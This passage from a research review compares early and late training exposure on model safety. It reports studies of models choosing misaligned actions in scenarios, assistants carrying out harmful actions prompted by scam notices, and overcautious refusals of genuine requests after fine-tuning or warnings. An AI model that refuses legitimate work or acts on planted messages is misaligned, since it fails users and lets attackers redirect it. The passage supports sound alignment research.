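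Before DPO, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%, so a developer testing them at that point would have seen no benefit from the safety text. The benefit appeared only during DPO. The table gives the erosion in percentage points on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and the unsafe part of XSTest:

| Last text before post-training | AdvBench | XSTest |
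|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.8 | 51.2 |
| Safety text, repeated to fill 500 million tokens | 7.2 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, one pass (219 million tokens) | 7.9 | 35.3 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 50.7 |

The third row controls for repetition. The safety corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens, so the main model trained on it more than twice, but a single pass worked almost as well.

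Lu and colleagues also checked whether the safety corpus contained the test questions. It overlapped with only 2 of the 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of the 200 from XSTest, but with 196 of 1,000 from a third test, BeaverTails. With all overlapping prompts removed, the safety text still reduced erosion from 33.0 to 27.8 points on BeaverTails and from 11.7 to 8.4 on AdvBench. The AdvBench reduction is somewhat smaller than in the table, which comes from a separate run.

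The last two rows are the most relevant to timing because both models were trained on the same text in opposite orders. The one trained on the safety text first lost about as many refusals as the model never trained on it, so 500 million tokens of web text were enough to cancel the benefit. But even this model saw the safety text only near the end of the experiment's pretraining. The researchers did not spread safety text through the first 49 billion tokens, so the result shows that the benefit of brief exposure fades quickly, not that the benefit of sustained early exposure would.

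The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of DPO to teach the models to find greatest common divisors. Both models learnt the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and by 6.1 points in the safety-text model. A one-billion-parameter model from another family, Pythia, showed the same pattern under DPO.

It is less clear that exposure to harmful examples caused the protection. A corpus of writing about how AI systems should behave gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety corpus. That is some evidence that the harmful scenarios and critiques mattered. But the model that finished on synthetic textbooks had a refusal rate not significantly different from the safety-text model's. With only three post-training runs per model, the experiment could easily miss a real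 difference, but textbooks shouldn't have produced a similar refusal rate if the harmful examples were essential.

The safety-text model also didn't get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web-text model on prompts that only look harmful, and 11.3 points more on toxic prompts. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. Late exposure to safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse. The equivalent for truthfulness would be a model that doubts true and false claims alike.

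The dose would also have to grow with the model's training. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the average protection fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, and results varied too much between runs to rule out zero. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. This may be partly because there was less erosion to prevent. At 4 trillion tokens, the web-text model still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57% for the model that branched off at 49 billion. Still, if the dose has to be 1% of pretraining, a model trained on 24 trillion tokens would need 240 billion tokens of safety text.

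Lu and colleagues tested sycophancy but not factual accuracy. The six models' sycophancy ranking changed with the scoring method, so those results are weak evidence about truthfulness.

### Documents about AI behaviour, early and late

*Alignment Pretraining* compares early and late insertion more directly. The researchers pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a stage with longer and better documents. For the filtered model, they used word lists to remove most discussion of AI, which was about 9% of the web text, and repeated other documents to keep the total constant. For two enriched models, they left the web text unfiltered and added about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a tempting but harmful choice. In one set of documents the AI makes the harmful choice, and in the other it declines and explains why.

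They then gave each base model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with one aligned and one misaligned action, so random guessing would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. They had written synthetic documents only for the questions based on articles.

| Corpus | Misaligned choices: article questions | Misaligned choices: textbook questions |
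|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with aligned examples. That model also did better than the filtered model, so the examples provided a benefit that filtering and post-training together did not.

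The model trained with extra misaligned examples fits the exposure hypothesis well. It was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that this may be the same effect Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts. But they trained only one model on each corpus, and the post-training data mostly concerned misuse and toxicity, so they could not show that the extra examples made misalignment easier to remove.

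To test timing, the researchers also added aligned examples only at the end of training. One model got about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. Another got the same amount after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. After post-training, the model that had seen aligned examples throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final billion tokens. Adding the examples late therefore worked nearly as well, with about a tenth of the synthetic text.

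Both models with late examples scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 51% for the model with examples throughout and 53% for the unfiltered model. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, all of them scored 10% or 11%. The MMLU loss may be partly chance, since there was only one run of each kind, but a developer who wants a more truthful model should check for it.

Adding aligned documents late in training worked, but the safety corpus of Lu and colleagues had little clear effect, even though both groups added about 500 million tokens after roughly 500 billion. One likely reason is that the aligned documents showed the behaviour that the test measured, while the safety corpus had to protect refusals from unrelated training. How closely the late examples match the intended use may matter more than their share of the training data.

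The kind of example mattered too. In a further experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on different texts in midtraining. Documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations worked far better than classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion. So a model that had seen little discussion of AI could still learn from late examples, as long as they showed the relevant decision.

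Examples of bad behaviour are riskier late in training. When the researchers added misaligned examples only near the end, the increase in misaligned choices survived post-training in some cases. Examples spread through all of pretraining did not have that effect. If this holds more generally, a developer who wants to show a model bad text without any correction should do it early, so that later training can counteract it.

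### Fine-tuning on 249 false notices

Fine-tuning can expose a model to false text even later in training and in smaller amounts. *Beyond Belief* tests assistants that can pay bills, fill in forms, send messages and edit a calendar. The researchers fine-tuned two finished models on 249 genuine notices and 249 false ones, such as a claim that a university is closing and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 pm. The models learnt to carry out the user's request when a notice was genuine. When it was false, they learnt to take no action and always give the same one-sentence reply, that the message shows signs of being false or a scam and that the user should verify it. The training never explained what was wrong with a particular notice.

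The researchers also trained control models only on genuine notices, with the same number of training examples. They tested all the models on 204 attacks adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. In some tests, they first asked the model to rate how credible the message was.

| Model and test | Harmful actions: no training → genuine only → false and genuine | Genuine requests carried out: no training → genuine only → false and genuine |
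|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% → 97.2% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 99.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% → 97.9% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% → 98.7% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 99.3% → 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% → 98.7% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.5% → 99.0% |

The control models, whose fine-tuning data contained no falsehoods, became more likely to act on falsehoods. Adding a few hundred false notices, each paired with the right response, more than reversed this increase, and the effect carried over to real attacks.

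The protection was much weaker when nobody asked for a credibility rating first, and for Llama it varied so much between training runs that the true effect could be zero. With the rating, Gemma also refused about one in six genuine requests, so some of its refusals were indiscriminate, while Llama's handling of genuine requests suffered very little.

The table reports the models' actions, which can differ greatly from their stated beliefs. Before any fine-tuning, five models carried out the harmful request for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated as untrustworthy. These models had some ability to detect falsehood, but their developers had little control over how the models used it.

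*Beyond Belief* reports changes in credibility ratings only for warnings placed in the prompt. A short warning about fraud helped all five models separate false notices from genuine ones, and significantly reduced harmful actions in four of them. Adding examples of misleading messages to the warning did no better in the main test, so seeing examples of falsehood just before a decision seems to add little to being told to watch for it. In Gemini 3.6 Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests the model carried out from 89% to 48%.

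The fine-tuning result shows that exposure late in training can change how an ordinary model handles false messages, but it doesn't show that the model could have done without earlier exposure. Llama and Gemma had already trained on large web corpora, which contain plenty of scams and warnings about scams, and 249 notices may have been enough only because the models could already recognise scams. The notices also test a narrow kind of truthfulness, since a model can learn to distrust urgent requests for money without getting any better at answering questions about medicine or history.

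### When harmless fine-tuning undoes a filter

A filtered model may also change in unexpected ways during later training, even when the new data is clean. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as nudity and violence. They then fine-tuned each one on about 3,000 attractive images, all of which four safety classifiers had judged safe. The table gives the share of generated images that were unsafe, on a test in which nine out of ten prompts tried to elicit them:

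| Unsafe images in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Fine-tuning on safe images made every model less safe, and of these four, the fully filtered model worsened the most. It still produced the fewest unsafe images, but its advantage over the model trained on data with 1.2% unsafe images (the natural share in that collection) fell from 4.0 points to 1.3.

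Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. That is plausible, because the filtered model could already combine harmless elements into an unsafe image. If so, the result may not apply to text. A language model can't learn the correct answer to a medical question by becoming more fluent, but it might state a wrong answer more convincingly. The researchers didn't try fine-tuning the models to avoid unsafe images, so the study doesn't show whether a filtered model would have learnt this more slowly.

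The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data can itself contain the unwanted behaviour, and removing it there is harder than it sounds. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research note from June 2026, examines several odd behaviours of Gemini models. One is a factual error in which the model, when asked to summarise a document dated 2026, sometimes produces text disputing that the year is 2026.

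The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts, using answers written by a finished Gemini model. The new model picked up the confusion about dates. They then dropped the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date, and the confusion barely changed. But when they kept those prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with answers from other models, the confusion disappeared.

One possible explanation is that milder signs of the behaviour remained in the other answers. Another is that the model inferred from them what kind of assistant it was supposed to be, and adopted the confusion about dates as part of that character. Google DeepMind could not decide between these explanations. It found that the behaviour carried over between Gemini models with different starting weights, which counts against it spreading through a hidden signal that only closely related models share.

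For a developer, deleting an error is different in practice from supplying the right answer. Dropping the date prompts left the model with no guidance about dates, so its answers followed what the rest of the data implied. A few hundred ordinary answers corrected it, without any examples of the mistake labelled as a mistake. This is evidence that late training can fix a specific false statement without exposure to falsehood, at least when the base model can already give the right answer.

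### Early or late

The case for early exposure rests mainly on two results. In *Safety Pretraining*, harmfulness tags seemed to work better when included in the pretraining text as well as the fine-tuning data, though the models compared also differed in other ways. In *Alignment Pretraining*, uncorrected bad examples caused no lasting harm when spread through pretraining but sometimes caused it when added at the end. The second result concerns when it is safest to show a model bad text, and doesn't establish that the model needs to see any.

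In *Alignment Pretraining*, late exposure to aligned examples gave most of their benefit, including in models whose earlier text had been filtered. *Beyond Belief* shows that fine-tuning can have a similar effect for some false messages in models with ordinary pretraining. In the order experiment by Lu and colleagues, brief training on safety text worked only when it came last. All three studies paired the bad examples with a better response. The experiments on planted misinformation show that a model readily learns a false claim when late training instead presents it as true.

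The other studies can't settle the question of timing. Li and colleagues mixed 4chan posts into the whole of pretraining, so adding them only late might have made toxicity just as easy to control. Friedrich and colleagues and Google DeepMind studied how later training changes the effects of filtering, but they didn't add bad examples at different times. For false statements, researchers still need to compare models pretrained with and without common myths, after giving each the same late set of corrected myths and testing it on different ones. If the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones, developers could remove the myths first and teach the corrections afterwards.
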